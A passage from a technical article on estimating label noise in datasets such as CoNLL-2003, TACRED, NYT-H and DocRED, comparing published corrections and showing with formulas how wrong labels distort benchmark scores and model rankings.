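Finding the worst types takes more work than estimating the overall rate, because nobody knows in advance which they are. Lin and colleagues simulated both tasks on CIFAR-10N, a version of the CIFAR-10 training images with noisier human labels. Their method needed a median of 790 checks to estimate the overall noise rate to within two percentage points. It needed 3,850 to estimate the average accuracy of the three worst classes to within 5% of its value. For 70% of those checks, it picked images at random from all that remained, to detect whether another class was worse.

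How much allocation helps also depends on the score being estimated. On the CoNLL-2003 news stories, it barely reduced the number of checks needed to estimate the overall token noise rate to within two points. When Lin and colleagues estimated the F1 of the original labels against the corrected ones to the same precision, they needed 2,638 checks with allocation and more than 10,000 without it. Most tokens are not part of a name, and those correctly left unlabelled don't count towards F1, so a random check usually adds little to the estimate.

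### Comparing many types at once

The more entity types a dataset has, the more likely it is that at least one type's confidence interval will miss its true error rate. WikiSER has 12 types, so with a separate 95% interval for each, the chance of at least one miss is 46% if the samples are independent. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% risk by 12, which gives each type a 99.6% interval that is nearly 50% wider.

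When an auditor picks out the entity type with the highest observed noise rate, that rate is usually an overestimate. If all 12 types have a true noise rate of 6% and reviewers check 50 mentions of each, there is a 62% chance that at least one type will show a rate of 12% or more. The auditor can avoid this bias by drawing a fresh sample of the selected type and estimating its rate from that sample alone.

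Partial pooling is an alternative that uses the other types as evidence. It pulls each type's rate towards the average, and pulls hardest where there are few checks. In its simplest form, for x errors in n checks,

pooled estimate = (x + k × m) ÷ (n + k)

where m is the average noise rate of the types and k is the weight given to that average, counted in imaginary checks. With m = 6% and k = 50, a type with no errors in 25 checks gets an estimate of 4% instead of 0%. A type with 8 errors in 25 gets 15% instead of 32%, while one with 80 errors in 250 gets 28%, because its own data outweigh the average. The auditor can set k by how much the observed rates differ beyond what chance would produce. The more they differ, the smaller k should be.

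If the type with 8 errors in 25 really has a noise rate of 30%, the pooled estimate is half the true rate. Pooling improves estimates on average across types, but it can hide an unusually noisy type that an auditor is looking for, so the raw count and its interval should appear alongside the pooled estimate.

Lin and colleagues tested a model-based form of pooling on the Kenyan wildlife records. For each combination of species label and camera station, the model also uses data from other stations with the same label, and for each label it uses data from the other labels. Estimating a diversity score (the effective number of species in the records) to within 5% took a median of 250 expert checks with this model, compared with 1,625 with their method that doesn't rely on the model being right. The model's interval contained the true score when the audit stopped in 96 of 100 simulated audits.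 But it contained the true score throughout the audit in only 71, so an auditor who looked at the interval earlier could easily have been misled.

### The matrix of original and corrected labels

A rate for each type still doesn't show what the wrong labels should have been. For that, the auditor counts every combination of original and corrected label in a matrix. The numbers below are invented:

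| Original label | Corrected: person | Corrected: organisation | Corrected: location | Corrected: no entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 291 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Organisation | 3 | 291 | 3 | 3 |
| Location | 2 | 45 | 350 | 3 |
| No label | 4 | 5 | 4 | – |

The correct labels are on the diagonal. Of the 1,000 original labels, 68 (6.8%) are wrong, and 13 entities have no label. Most cells off the diagonal contain between two and five errors, as expected from scattered slips. The exception is the cell for organisations mislabelled as locations, which contains 45 errors, two thirds of the wrong labels. Almost no locations were mislabelled as organisations.

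Such a lopsided cell suggests that annotators followed a rule that the reviewers reject. The auditor should read the 45 cases. If nearly all of them are sports teams named after cities, clarifying one guideline and searching for team names will correct most of the errors, and the remaining noise rate is 2.3%. Retraining careless annotators would not help. Frequent errors in both directions between two types can also indicate a guideline problem, for example if the rules don't mention airports and each annotator has made a different choice.

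The matrix also gives two noise rates for each type. Along the rows, 12.5% of "location" labels are wrong, compared with 3% of "organisation" labels. Down the columns, 15% of true organisations have another label or none, compared with 2.5% of true locations. Locations therefore have the higher noise rate by row, and organisations by column. An auditor can stratify only by row, because the number of true organisations is unknown until someone has corrected the data.

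The last row and column matter because many disputes are about whether a phrase is an entity at all. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) reports that when speech transcripts were annotated a second time, 88% of the disagreements between the two rounds were about finding the entity or its boundaries, and most came from a few recurring differences between the rounds. A matrix of types alone would have left out most of these disagreements. Counting tokens instead of mentions makes them easier to include, since every token has a label, even if that label is "not an entity".

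Guidelines can also change while annotators are working. In *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of research literature on prion diseases, annotators at first left "brain" unlabelled, but the final rules classed it as an anatomical location. They also marked whole phrases such as "sensitivity of 61%" where the final rules required only the number. If the early documents had not been corrected, these mistakes would have been concentrated in a few cells of the matrix. Splitting the matrix by annotation date is a simple way to detect such errors.

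Some labeling errors affect the results more than others. In the Kenyan records, mistaking cattle for lions adds a rare species to the count, while confusing two common species changes little. The labels that Lin and colleagues started with implied a diversity of 8.16 species. After expert correction it was 4.94, a difference that could not be predicted from the 13% noise rate alone.

### Successive corrections of CoNLL-2003

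Of the entity datasets discussed here, CoNLL-2003 has had the most public corrections. Its four types are person, organisation, location and miscellaneous, which covers names that fit none of the other three. The news stories date from 1996 and the corrections from 2019 to 2024, so the figures describe an old dataset under its original and revised rules, not the quality of current annotation.

For *CrossWeigh*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2019) trained five annotators on the original guidelines and had two of them check each test sentence. The two agreed 95.66% of the time. If their labels and the original ones did not all match, the team checked the sentence again. The team corrected 186 sentences, the 5.38% mentioned earlier. In one table of shipments, the annotators worked out from neighbouring lines that "Seagramd ace" was a ship.

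Wang and colleagues left some labelling patterns unchanged because the original annotators had applied them consistently. For example, fixtures such as "MINNESOTA AT MILWAUKEE" name two teams, but the annotators labelled the visitors as an organisation and the hosts as a location. Wang and colleagues found only one exception in more than 100 cases.

Reiss, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus*, searched the entire corpus for errors. They used groups of models to flag labels, starting with the outputs of the 16 systems entered in the original 2003 competition. They preferred mediocre models because very accurate ones would have learned to reproduce the mistakes. Reviewers examined 3,182 flagged labels and found 850 to be wrong, then found 470 more errors nearby. These 1,320 errors made up 3.8% of all labels, but the rate in the test portion was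 7.5% (421 of 5,648).

Because this was a targeted audit, 3.8% is a minimum, and the difference between portions is partly due to how labels were selected for review. The models' predictions matched the labels most often in the training portion, which most of the models had been trained on, so they flagged only 4.5% of labels there, compared with 22.6% in the test portion. Reviewers therefore checked a much smaller share of the training portion and had less chance of finding its errors.

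The search method also affected the mix of errors. The table gives each kind's share of the errors found by three of the methods:

| Kind of error | Example | 2003 systems | Newer models | Found by hand nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | The city of Antwerp as an organisation | 45.7% | 49.7% | 67.7% |
| Not an entity | "Wednesday" as an organisation | 10.6% | 9.7% | 19.5% |
| Missing | A name without a label | 17.4% | 7.7% | 5.3% |
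| Wrong boundary | "Ingeborg Helen" without her surname, Markein | 13.2% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| Wrong type and boundary | "ARAB" as miscellaneous, for the football club Arab Contractors | 2.6% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Sentence split inside a name | "Berlin" cut off from "Grand Prix" | 5.3% | 16.6% | 0.6% |
| Word boundary | Two words run together | 5.3% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

Wrong types were the largest group with every method and made up 48% of all errors. The other shares vary widely by method. Names cut in two by a faulty sentence break are three times as common among the errors found by the newer models as among those found by the 2003 systems, whose file format could not represent a name that crosses such a break. An auditor needs a random sample to estimate how common each kind of error is.

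Rücker and Akbik built CleanCoNLL from this corrected version. They linked names to Wikipedia pages and derived each name's type from the page's category, which is why national teams became organisations. They then trained models on sentences that did not contain a given set of names and had the models label those names. The first round flagged 1,020 labels, of which the annotators changed 521. A second round, limited to types, flagged 709 and led to 98 changes. A third, limited to boundaries, led to boundary changes in 450 sentences.

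The result differs from the original in 7.0% of labels, but the published totals reveal how unevenly the changes fell:

| Type | Original | Reiss and colleagues | CleanCoNLL | Net change from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 10,645 | 10,103 | 9,399 | −11.7% |
| Organisation | 9,323 | 9,922 | 10,492 | +12.5% |
| Person | 10,059 | 9,983 | 9,947 | −1.1% |
| Miscellaneous | 5,062 | 4,933 | 5,419 | +7.1% |

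These are net changes, in which labels that left a type and labels that joined it cancel out, so they show only the minimum amount of change. There were 1,246 fewer location labels after the correction, so it must have changed, removed or merged at least 11.7% of the original ones. Persons may have had far fewer errors, but the 1.1% is only a minimum too. Locations lost almost exactly as many labels as organisations gained, which fits Rücker and Akbik's description of sports teams named after places being moved from location to organisation. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NoiseBench*, compared the two versions on part of the training data and found that 74% of the differences were in the entity type.

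### Why the corrections differ

Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024) made the most recent of the four corrections, *CoNLL#*. They compared three earlier corrections of the test portion, including those by Wang and colleagues and by Reiss and colleagues, and decided which label to keep wherever these disagreed. They changed 457 token labels from the original. They also found that 43 of the 59 tables of sports results had a false sentence break in the first headline, always between the 16th and 20th characters, so the fault clearly lies in the software that prepared the text.

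Rueda and colleagues then compared their own version with CleanCoNLL and the version by Reiss and colleagues. All three are careful corrections of the same text, but their labels do not all match on 802 of about 50,400 tokens, which is more than Rueda and colleagues had found wrong in the original.

Much of this spread depends on the annotation guidelines. Under the original guidelines, a local team named after a place is an organisation, but a national team named after its country is a location. Labelling "Tasmania" as a location is therefore an error when it refers to the Australian state's team, while the same label is correct for "Japan" when it refers to the national football team. CrossWeigh and CoNLL# keep this distinction. CleanCoNLL labels both kinds of team as organisations, which is easier to apply consistently but means that many of its corrections change labels that were right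 under the old rule. Reiss and colleagues had mostly done the same, but Rücker and Akbik point to two sentences about Australian national teams where they labelled "Australia" as a location in one and an organisation in the other.

Rueda and colleagues corrected only the test portion, so they had reason to keep the old rules. Models would still learn from the original training labels, and a new rule in the test portion would mark predictions wrong for following the old one. Rueda and colleagues accepted the label chosen by Reiss and colleagues in fewer than 5% of the cases where the two versions differed.

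One decision about adjectives had an even larger effect. The original labels put words such as "Italian" and "Serbian" under miscellaneous. Rücker and Akbik at first relabelled them as locations or organisations, depending on what they referred to, and 14.9% of the labels in the corpus changed. When they restored the original rule for adjectives, the figure fell to 7.0%, so the change of rule had accounted for more than half of the apparent noise.

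Reiss and colleagues offer a different explanation for why their error rate is 0.78 points higher than CrossWeigh's, which is that they read whole documents while the other team saw isolated sentences. But Wang and colleagues write that their annotators could look at the surrounding paragraph, which is how they identified the ship. The 0.78-point gap is also meaningless, because CrossWeigh's 5.38% is a share of sentences, while Reiss and colleagues' 6.16% is a share of test labels, not counting errors from faulty sentence and word breaks.

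CrossWeigh and CoNLL# give better estimates of the share of labels that are wrong under the dataset's own guidelines, because CleanCoNLL's 7.0% also includes labels that changed because the rules changed, such as the rule for national teams. But CleanCoNLL is the better choice for someone who wants consistent labels and can also train on the corrected version.

### Correct predictions counted as errors

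Rücker and Akbik also measured how often label noise makes a model look wrong. They trained the same kind of model on each version of the corpus and drew 100 predictions counted as errors from each test portion. Two experts decided whether the model was wrong, the reference label was wrong, or both answers were defensible. With the original labels, 47% of these supposed errors were correct predictions. The share was 31% with the labels by Reiss and colleagues and 6% with CleanCoNLL.

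Chance can't explain a fall of that size, since the Wilson intervals for the first and last figures, 38% to 57% and 3% to 12%, don't overlap. A greater concern is that the judges were the same two people who had corrected the corpus, so they were likely to favour their own labels. Under their new rule, a prediction of "organisation" for a national team would also count as correct even where the original guidelines called for "location". The true improvement may therefore be smaller.

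The 47% is a share of the model's counted errors, not of all labels. Because the model was right about most mentions, a modest number of wrong labels could make up almost half of its few apparent errors. In a separate quality check of 100 sentences, Rücker and Akbik found about 10% of mentions wrong or missing in the original and 1% in CleanCoNLL. They drew those sentences only from ones where the two versions differed, so these percentages aren't noise rates for the corpus either.

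### Newer figures by type

*A Scalable Framework for Automated NER Annotation Correction in Low-Resource Languages* (Ehsan and Solorio, 2026) contains a real case much like the invented one with the rare type. The study examined datasets in Urdu, Sindhi and Shahmukhi, a script in which people in Pakistan write Punjabi. Ehsan and Solorio first searched the training texts for known names that had no label. In the Sindhi data, this search suggested that 10.6% of all entities were unlabelled, but that 60% of organisations were. Organisations are so rare in that data that they barely affect the overall figure.

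Ehsan and Solorio then had models fill in missing labels over several rounds. The table shows what share of each type's labels was absent from the original, first by the name search and then in the final version:

| Dataset | Persons | Locations | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 12%, then 14% | 17%, then 16% | 39%, then 41% |
| Sindhi | 3%, then 0.3% | 6%, then none | 60%, then 45% |
| Shahmukhi | 3%, then 26% | 14%, then 2% | 18%, then 6% |

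For Urdu and Sindhi, organisations are the worst type by both methods. For Shahmukhi, organisations are worst in the first count and persons in the second. A search for known names ignores context, so it can label an ordinary word that matches a name, and models can repeat their own mistakes from round to round. Ehsan and Solorio acknowledge that higher counts don't prove the added labels correct. Models trained on the final versions did score 1.4 to 4 points higher on test data that a person had revised, which suggests that many of the additions are right. But nobody re-checked a random sample of the additions by type, which would be needed to tell which Shahmukhi count is more accurate.

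Other reports break down the errors by entity type but not the labels. *FiNERweb* (2025), a multilingual dataset whose makers used a language model to judge its quality, lists 4,062 missing and 3,961 wrong annotations against a total of 66,329. Persons account for 29% of the missing annotations and 23% of the wrong ones, but this may simply be because they are the most common type. Cultural references account for 25% of the wrong annotations. If they are much rarer than persons, as seems likely, their noise rate is far higher than that of persons, but calculating it would require the number of annotations of each type.

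## How errors are spread across relation types

A relation label can be wrong because of an error in either entity it connects or in the relation itself. In the sentence about Anna Reed, the "works for" label is right only if the annotator marked and typed both names correctly, chose the right relation, and pointed it from Reed to the bookmaker. The text also has to state the relation. If it said only that Reed had visited the firm's office, "works for" would be a guess, even if it were true.

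A relation annotation is correct only if both entity labels and the relation type are correct, so errors in any of them add to the noise rate for relations. Suppose 5% of entity labels are wrong, independently of one another, and annotators choose the wrong relation for 10% of the pairs in which both entities are right. The noise rate for relations is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 19%.

Most pairs of entities have no relation, and annotators have to label those correctly too. A document with 20 entities has 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs. If annotators label 20 pairs with a relation and the other 360 with "no relation", and only 5% of the "no relation" labels are wrong, the document is missing 18 relations, almost as many as the annotators found.

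### Agreement in the gut–brain corpus

GutBrainIE, the collection of gut–brain abstracts discussed earlier, shows that people find relations much harder to annotate than entities. In *A Domain-Specific Curated Benchmark for Entity and Document-Level Relation Extraction*, Martinelli, Marchesin and colleagues (2026) gave seven experts the same five abstracts and told them not to consult each other. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.89 for entities and 0.43 for relations.

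Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counted two experts as agreeing on a relation only if they had also marked both of its entities identically. If experts match on one entity 89% of the time, they match on two about 79% of the time. Kappa isn't a percentage, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from the relations themselves. The guidelines define 17 relations, which can connect 13 types of entity in 55 ways. For example, a chemical can be linked to gut microbes because it affects them or because they produce it.

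Two of the experts then reviewed all the abstracts from this phase and corrected or removed 204 entities and 135 relations. These abstracts have about 2.5 entities for every relation, so a relation was roughly 1.7 times as likely as an entity to need a correction. About a third of the relation corrections concerned direction, another third concerned the choice of relation, and the rest involved relations that the text didn't sufficiently support.

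Forty master's students trained by the experts did much worse. Their agreement with the experts was 0.50 for entities and 0.17 for relations, largely because they marked relations that the guidelines rule out. The corpus totals are consistent with this: students marked about as many entities per abstract as experts (31 against 28), but far more relations (21 against 12). As a result, 69% of the relations in the human-annotated part of GutBrainIE come from students. The development and test portions contain only expert labels, and the students' work is marked in the training data, so users can leave it out.

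### Three audits of TACRED

TACRED has 106,264 examples, each a sentence with a marked subject entity and object entity. Crowd workers labelled each pair with one of 41 relations, such as "city of birth", or with "no relation", which makes up about 80% of the labels. TACRED's creators estimated that 6.7% of the labels are wrong, based on 20 errors in 300 random examples (Wilson interval 4.4% to 10.1%).

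In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) re-checked selected examples from TACRED's development and test sets. They ran 49 models and selected the roughly 5,000 examples that at least half of the models got wrong, plus, for comparison, about 1,000 easy examples that at least 39 models got right. Annotators with a background in linguistics chose labels without knowing which option was the original. They changed 51% of the labels on the hard examples and between 8% and 9% on the easy ones.

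In *Re-TACRED*, Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) had 243 crowd workers relabel the entire dataset. Workers first had to get a perfect score on a qualifying test, and one in five of the sentences they labelled was a control with a known answer. The new labels differ from the originals in 23.9% of sentences.

| | Creators | Alt and colleagues | Stoica and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 300 random examples | About 5,000 that most models missed | The whole dataset, minus 14,797 unsuitable sentences |
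| Rules | Original | Original | Partly revised |
| Labels found wrong or changed | 6.7% | 51% | 23.9% |
| Average F1 of models | Not measured | 62.1 before, 70.1 after | 67.4 before, 81.7 after |

The F1 figures come from different models, 49 for Alt and colleagues and three for Stoica and colleagues, who also trained their models on the new labels. Alt and colleagues changed only 6.4% of the test labels, but F1 rose by eight points. The effect was this large because F1 doesn't count correct predictions of "no relation", and only 21% of the test labels name a relation.

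### How all three rates can be right

The 51% applies only to the examples that most models missed. The test portion had 1,923 of these among its 15,509 examples, and the annotators changed the labels of 960. The noise rate there is therefore at least 6.2%.

This minimum is already close to the creators' estimate of 6.7%. If that were the true rate for the test portion, a list covering 12% of the examples would have included more than nine tenths of the errors. On ImageNet, a list covering a similar share of the examples included 40% of the errors. The true rate for TACRED is therefore probably well above 6.7%.

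The sample includes too few easy examples labeled "no relation" to estimate the overall noise rate precisely. Alt and colleagues drew up to 20 easy test examples for each label, so they had 407 with a relation but only 20 with "no relation". The annotators changed 38 of the 407 labels and none of the 20. With a sample that small, up to about 14% of the more than 11,000 easy "no relation" labels could still be wrong. Projecting both results to the remaining test examples gives a noise rate between about 7% and 18%.

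The 23.9% also includes labels that changed because the annotation guidelines changed. In nearly 10% of TACRED's sentences, the two marked entities refer to the same person, as when "her" refers to Holly in a sentence about Holly's jewellery. The original guidelines had a relation for a person's alternative names but didn't mention pronouns, so some workers chose "no relation" and others chose "other family". Stoica and colleagues created an "identity" relation for these cases. They also widened "headquarters" to cover any branch or office, which helped raise the number of labels connecting organisations to places by two thirds. Almost all the additional labels had previously been "no relation".

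If the pronouns account for ten of the 23.9 percentage points, about 14 remain. The effect on F1 is consistent with this. On relations whose definitions Stoica and colleagues did not change, the three models gained an average of 7.4 points, about half their overall gain of 14.3.

A true noise rate of about 14% under the original rules would therefore fit the two later audits. It doesn't quite fit the creators' check, because at that rate a random sample of 300 would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing 20 or fewer errors. The creators probably missed about half of the errors or accepted doubtful labels, as reviewers tend to do when they can see the existing label.

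Stoica and colleagues dropped 1,058 sentences that were not in English and 13,739 others, mainly because the marking covered only part of a name. In "Champions League", for example, only "Champions" might be marked, so workers couldn't tell whether it meant the competition or a group of people. These were among the sentences workers disagreed on most, so the 23.9% excludes some of TACRED's most doubtful labels.

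### Which TACRED labels are wrong

The most common type of change differed between the two relabellings. In the audit by Alt and colleagues, 49% of the changes removed a relation and 36% added one where the original label was "no relation". In Re-TACRED, 16% removed a relation and 75% added one. Much of this difference comes from how the examples were selected, because "no relation" makes up only about a third of the hard examples but 80% of the dataset.

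Parekh, Anand and Awekar (2023), in *Noise in Relation Classification Dataset TACRED*, also trace most of the noise to "no relation", based only on how models behaved. Five models reached an F1 of 87% to 89% on data without "no relation" examples and 63% to 67% on data with them. This gap doesn't prove that labels are wrong, since recognising that two entities are unrelated may be hard.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022) provide stronger evidence in *Revisiting DocRED*. With a different model, they measured a gap of 19 points on TACRED and only 6 on Re-TACRED. When they changed 30% of Re-TACRED's relation labels to "no relation", the gap widened to 28 points. False "no relation" labels can therefore produce a gap like the one in TACRED.

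Re-TACRED's published totals imply that the new labels replaced about 23% of the "no relation" labels and about 26% of the others. Workers were no more reliable when they decided that a relation existed. Most of the errors are in "no relation" labels because that class is by far the largest.

Relations between people and places had some of the most labelling errors. Alt and colleagues list "cities of residence" among the labels most often wrong, along with "other family" and an organisation's "alternate names". One worker labelled Havana as Alan Gross's place of residence because police had arrested him at the airport there. In another sentence, a worker missed that two men named Chertoff were cousins.

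In Re-TACRED, 44.6% of the sentences labelled "cities of residence" received a different label, while the number labelled "city of birth" rose by 41.8%. More than half of the new birth labels had been residence labels. Some of the replaced labels were not errors under the original rules. If a sentence calls someone a "native of Potomac", Alt and colleagues accept both birth and residence, while Stoica and colleagues allow only birth because they wanted one label per sentence. The number of sentences labelled "other family" fell by 40%, mostly because Re-TACRED labels the pronoun cases "identity" instead.

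Relations between organisations are ambiguous for a different reason. The original guidelines distinguish an organisation that chose to join another from one that the other owns. A single sentence often doesn't show which applies, and Stoica and colleagues sometimes had to search the internet to find out. They merged the two relations, so Re-TACRED can't show how often the original workers confused them.

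Parekh and colleagues found that models also confuse "founded by" with "top members or employees", even without the "no relation" examples. Founders often run their organisations, so both labels can be correct for the same person and organisation. Auditors need a rule for such overlaps before they count either label as an error.

### Wrong entities in TACRED

Some relation labels were wrong because the entity types given to the workers were wrong. In a random sample of 1,000 examples, Stoica and colleagues found that about 5% had the wrong type for at least one entity. In one, the Thomas More Law Center was marked as a person. The original workers could choose only among relations that fit the given types, so when a type was wrong, the correct relation might not be on their list, and "no relation" became the natural choice.

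In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?*, Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) report a higher figure for the test portion, where more than 10% of examples have a wrongly marked entity. They compared TACRED's entities with a model's output and manually checked the cases where they differed. Their examples include the Bank of America marked as a person and "his" marked as an organisation. The figure is higher partly because it includes wrong boundaries as well as wrong types. It is also a minimum, since the search would have missed any mistake the model shared with TACRED.

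An entity error does not always make the relation label wrong. If an annotator marks a law centre as a person, but the sentence states no relation between it and any other entity, "no relation" is still the correct label. Alt and colleagues ignored small boundary errors that left the meaning of the relation unchanged.

### Labels copied from a database

Distant supervision labels sentences using a database of known facts instead of human annotators. If the database records that Steve Jobs founded Apple, a program labels every sentence that mentions both with "founder". This includes sentences that don't say he founded it, such as "Steve Jobs left Apple in 1985."

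Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accurate and Consistent Evaluation*, measured how often this happens in a widely used dataset of *New York Times* articles. They had people check 9,955 automatically labelled sentences for a new test set, NYT-H. Two annotators decided whether each sentence expressed the assigned relation, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed 5,202 labels, so 48% were wrong. The rate varied enormously by relation:

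| Relation | Sentences | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Person and their company | 591 | 21% |
| Parent and child | 57 | 21% |
| Nationality | 1,128 | 35% |
| Place within a larger place | 4,475 | 38% |
| Company founder | 149 | 53% |
| Place of death | 193 | 72% |
| Place where a person lived | 861 | 74% |
| Place of birth | 383 | 91% |
| Capital of a country | 570 | 92% |

The database may be right in all of these cases, but the error rate depends on how often a sentence that mentions both entities also states how they are related. Newspapers usually mention a manager and a company together because the manager works there. But they mention Paris and France together for many reasons, and rarely to say that Paris is the capital.

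The overall rate of 48% depends heavily on one relation, because "place within a larger place" accounts for 45% of the sentences. The plain average over all 21 relations is 59%, which is more comparable to Zhu and colleagues' macro-averaged scores. Some individual rates are also less certain than one would expect from the number of sentences. For example, the 570 sentences about capitals mention only 48 pairs of places, and sentences about the same pair probably resemble each other.

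Developers sometimes defend distant supervision with the weaker assumption that at least one sentence about each entity pair states the relation. In NYT-H, this held for only 61% of the combinations of entity pair and relation. For the capital relation, it held for 17 of 48 combinations.

Alt and colleagues cite an older estimate of 31% noise in a similar dataset, averaged over three relations (nationality, place of birth and one place containing another) with 100 random sentences for each. The average for the same relations in NYT-H is 55%, so either the annotators were stricter or the sentences differed. Alt and colleagues point out that 31% is lower than the share of wrong human labels in their own audit. This doesn't show that people label relations less accurately than a database does, because the audit used examples that most models missed, while the 31% came from random sentences.

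NYT-H also provides no information about relations missing from the database. Zhu and colleagues write that their test set contains no false "no relation" labels, but this is only because they left out the sentences with that label. Those 550,720 sentences form a separate set that nobody checked, and some of them surely state relations that the database didn't contain.

### Relations missing from DocRED

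DocRED consists of 5,053 Wikipedia articles or excerpts with an average of about 20 entities each. It was meant to cover relations across the whole text, not just within single sentences, which meant about 390 entity pairs per document and 96 possible relations for each pair. To save work, annotators started from a list of suggestions, on average 20 from Wikidata and 8 from a model. They were supposed to remove wrong suggestions and add missing relations, and they ended up with an average of 12.5 relations per document.

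Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, drew 96 documents at random from DocRED's validation set and had two experts relabel them. Each expert examined every entity pair without seeing any suggestions, which took about half an hour per document. Their kappa was 0.68, and they settled their differences by discussion. The experts' labels combined with DocRED's own, which Huang and colleagues assumed to be correct, gave 3,308 relations. DocRED had 1,214 of them, so 63% were missing.

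The original annotators added only 47 (2%) of the 2,141 relations missing from the list of suggestions. Their additions were mostly the easiest ones to spot. In about 45% of them, a single sentence mentions both entities, compared with about 20% of all missing relations. Most also involve an entity from the first three sentences of the document. Huang and colleagues blame the task design. Annotators could check a suggestion by looking at one pair of entities, but to find an omission they had to go through every pair, which the list was supposed to spare them.

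DocRED lacked 58% of the relations of popular types and 68% of the others. Huang and colleagues call 25 of the 96 relation types popular because they are among the 100 that Wikidata uses most. Relations involving less famous entities were also missing more often. For example, the annotations for the document about the actor Michael Imperioli list him as a cast member of *The Sopranos* and *Law & Order* but not of *Detroit 1-8-7* or *Mad Dogs*, although the text mentions all four roles in similar ways.

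A random audit of DocRED's listed relations would not have revealed the missing ones. If experts had confirmed all 1,214, they would have reported a noise rate of 0%, although recall was 37%. Checking a few unlabelled pairs would have helped little, because about 94% of all pairs still have no relation after correction, compared with 97% before. An auditor who drew 200 unlabelled pairs at random would find only about six with a missing relation. The noise rate among pairs is only 3%, even though almost two thirds of the relations are missing.

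Tan and colleagues corrected DocRED on a larger scale to produce Re-DocRED. They trained three models on parts of the data and used them to suggest relations for the rest. Two annotators checked each suggestion, and a third settled disagreements. In the first round, which covered 4,053 documents, the annotators accepted 79% of the suggestions. A second round for the 1,000 development and test documents produced another 14 suggestions per document, and the annotators accepted 43% of them. Tan and colleagues then used rules to add relations that follow from others. For example, if A is B's sibling, B is also A's sibling.

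The average number of relations per development and test document rose from 12.3 to 34.7, which implies that about 65% had been missing. The F1 of four models rose by 13 to 14 points. The training documents average 28.1 relations and are probably still missing some, since they went through only one round.

The two teams reached almost the same total, as Huang and colleagues' documents contain 34.5 relations on average. Roughly two thirds of the relations were therefore probably missing, although the two teams may not have found the same ones. Neither team re-checked the relations that DocRED already had, so their results don't give a noise rate for those. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that Re-DocRED may still be incomplete. Its annotators could accept only relations that a model had suggested, though rules added some others.

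Evidence from November 2026 supports that concern. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) compares facts that AI models extracted from documents with 17,284 reference facts, probably from Re-DocRED, whose development set has about that many. Two other AI models judged a sample of the extracted facts that counted as wrong. By their judgments, the documents supported an estimated 20.5% of one extraction model's supposed errors and 15.8% of another's, although the reference labels lacked these facts.

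These percentages describe only what the two models extracted, so they are not noise rates for the dataset. The models recovered just 21% and 15% of the reference facts, so they may also have overlooked many of the missing relations. The verdicts are uncertain too, particularly about which relation is the right one, where the judges' kappa was only 0.45 for one model and 0.39 for the other. In 30 of 48 errors of one kind, for instance, the model used a general "location" relation where the reference label gave the administrative area. Some such mismatches are mistakes under Wikidata's definitions, while others only break a convention of the dataset.

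## What a noise rate does to scores, rankings and training

A model's benchmark score is usually the share of items where its answer matches the reference label. When the label is wrong, the model loses a point for the right answer and gains one for giving the same wrong answer. These errors can shift a score by at most the noise rate. Whether they change the order of two models depends on how often each model's answers match the wrong labels.

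### Observed accuracy and the score ceiling

Let ε be the noise rate, a the model's accuracy on correctly labelled items, and b the share of wrongly labelled items on which its answer matches the wrong label. Then

observed accuracy = (1 − ε)a + εb

If 6% of labels are wrong, a model that matches 97% of the correct labels and 5% of the wrong ones scores 0.94 × 97% + 0.06 × 5%, or about 91.5%.

A model that answers every item correctly has a = 100% and b = 0, so it scores 1 − ε, or 94%. Correct answers alone can't take any model above this ceiling. A model with a higher score s must be matching wrong labels, and the formula gives the minimum:

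b ≥ [s − (1 − ε)] ÷ ε

A score of 96% on this benchmark would mean that the model reproduces at least a third of the wrong labels.

BIRD, the database-query benchmark, is a more extreme case. Zhou and colleagues estimate that 37% of its development tasks are faulty, so a system that matched only the correct references would score at most 63%, yet leading systems score above 80%. If the tasks behind those scores are equally noisy, the systems match at least 46% of the faulty references. The scoring compares the rows that two queries return. Some of these matches are therefore harmless, because a faulty query can return the right rows by luck, but the rest give systems points for wrong answers.

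The formula applies to accuracy. Scores such as F1, which ignore some correct answers, can react more strongly, as the corrections to TACRED showed.

### When the worse model scores higher

Suppose two models take the same test, in which 6% of the labels are wrong:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correctly labelled items (a) | 97% | 96% |
| Matches with wrong labels (b) | 5% | 30% |
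| Observed accuracy | 91.5% | 92.0% |

Model B is less accurate but comes out ahead, because it gains 1.5 points from wrong labels and loses only 0.9 on the correct ones. In general, B overtakes A when

b(B) − b(A) > [(1 − ε) ÷ ε] × [a(A) − a(B)]

At 6% noise, the factor in the first bracket is 15.7, so B needs a lead of more than 15.7 points in matching wrong labels to outweigh A's one-point lead. B's lead is 25 points. The order of these two models reverses at any noise rate above 1 ÷ 26, or 3.8%.

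| Noise rate | Lead in b that cancels a one-point lead in a |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 points |
| 3% | 32 points |
| 6% | 15.7 points |
| 20% | 4 points |
| 37% | 1.7 points |

Wrong labels can add at most the noise rate, ε, to a model's lead over a rival, and they add that much only if the model matches all of them and the rival matches none. If the lead is larger than ε, the model is therefore certain to be more accurate than its rival on the correctly labelled items. If the lead is smaller, confirming this requires measuring b.

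Measuring b is harder than measuring ε. In the audit that found 14 wrong labels among 200, a model that matched 4 of the 14 would have an estimated b of 29%, with an interval from 12% to 55%. A targeted audit finds more wrong labels, but usually ones that models disagree with. Estimates of b from those labels will tend to be too low, particularly for models similar to the ones that flagged them.

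### Scattered and systematic errors

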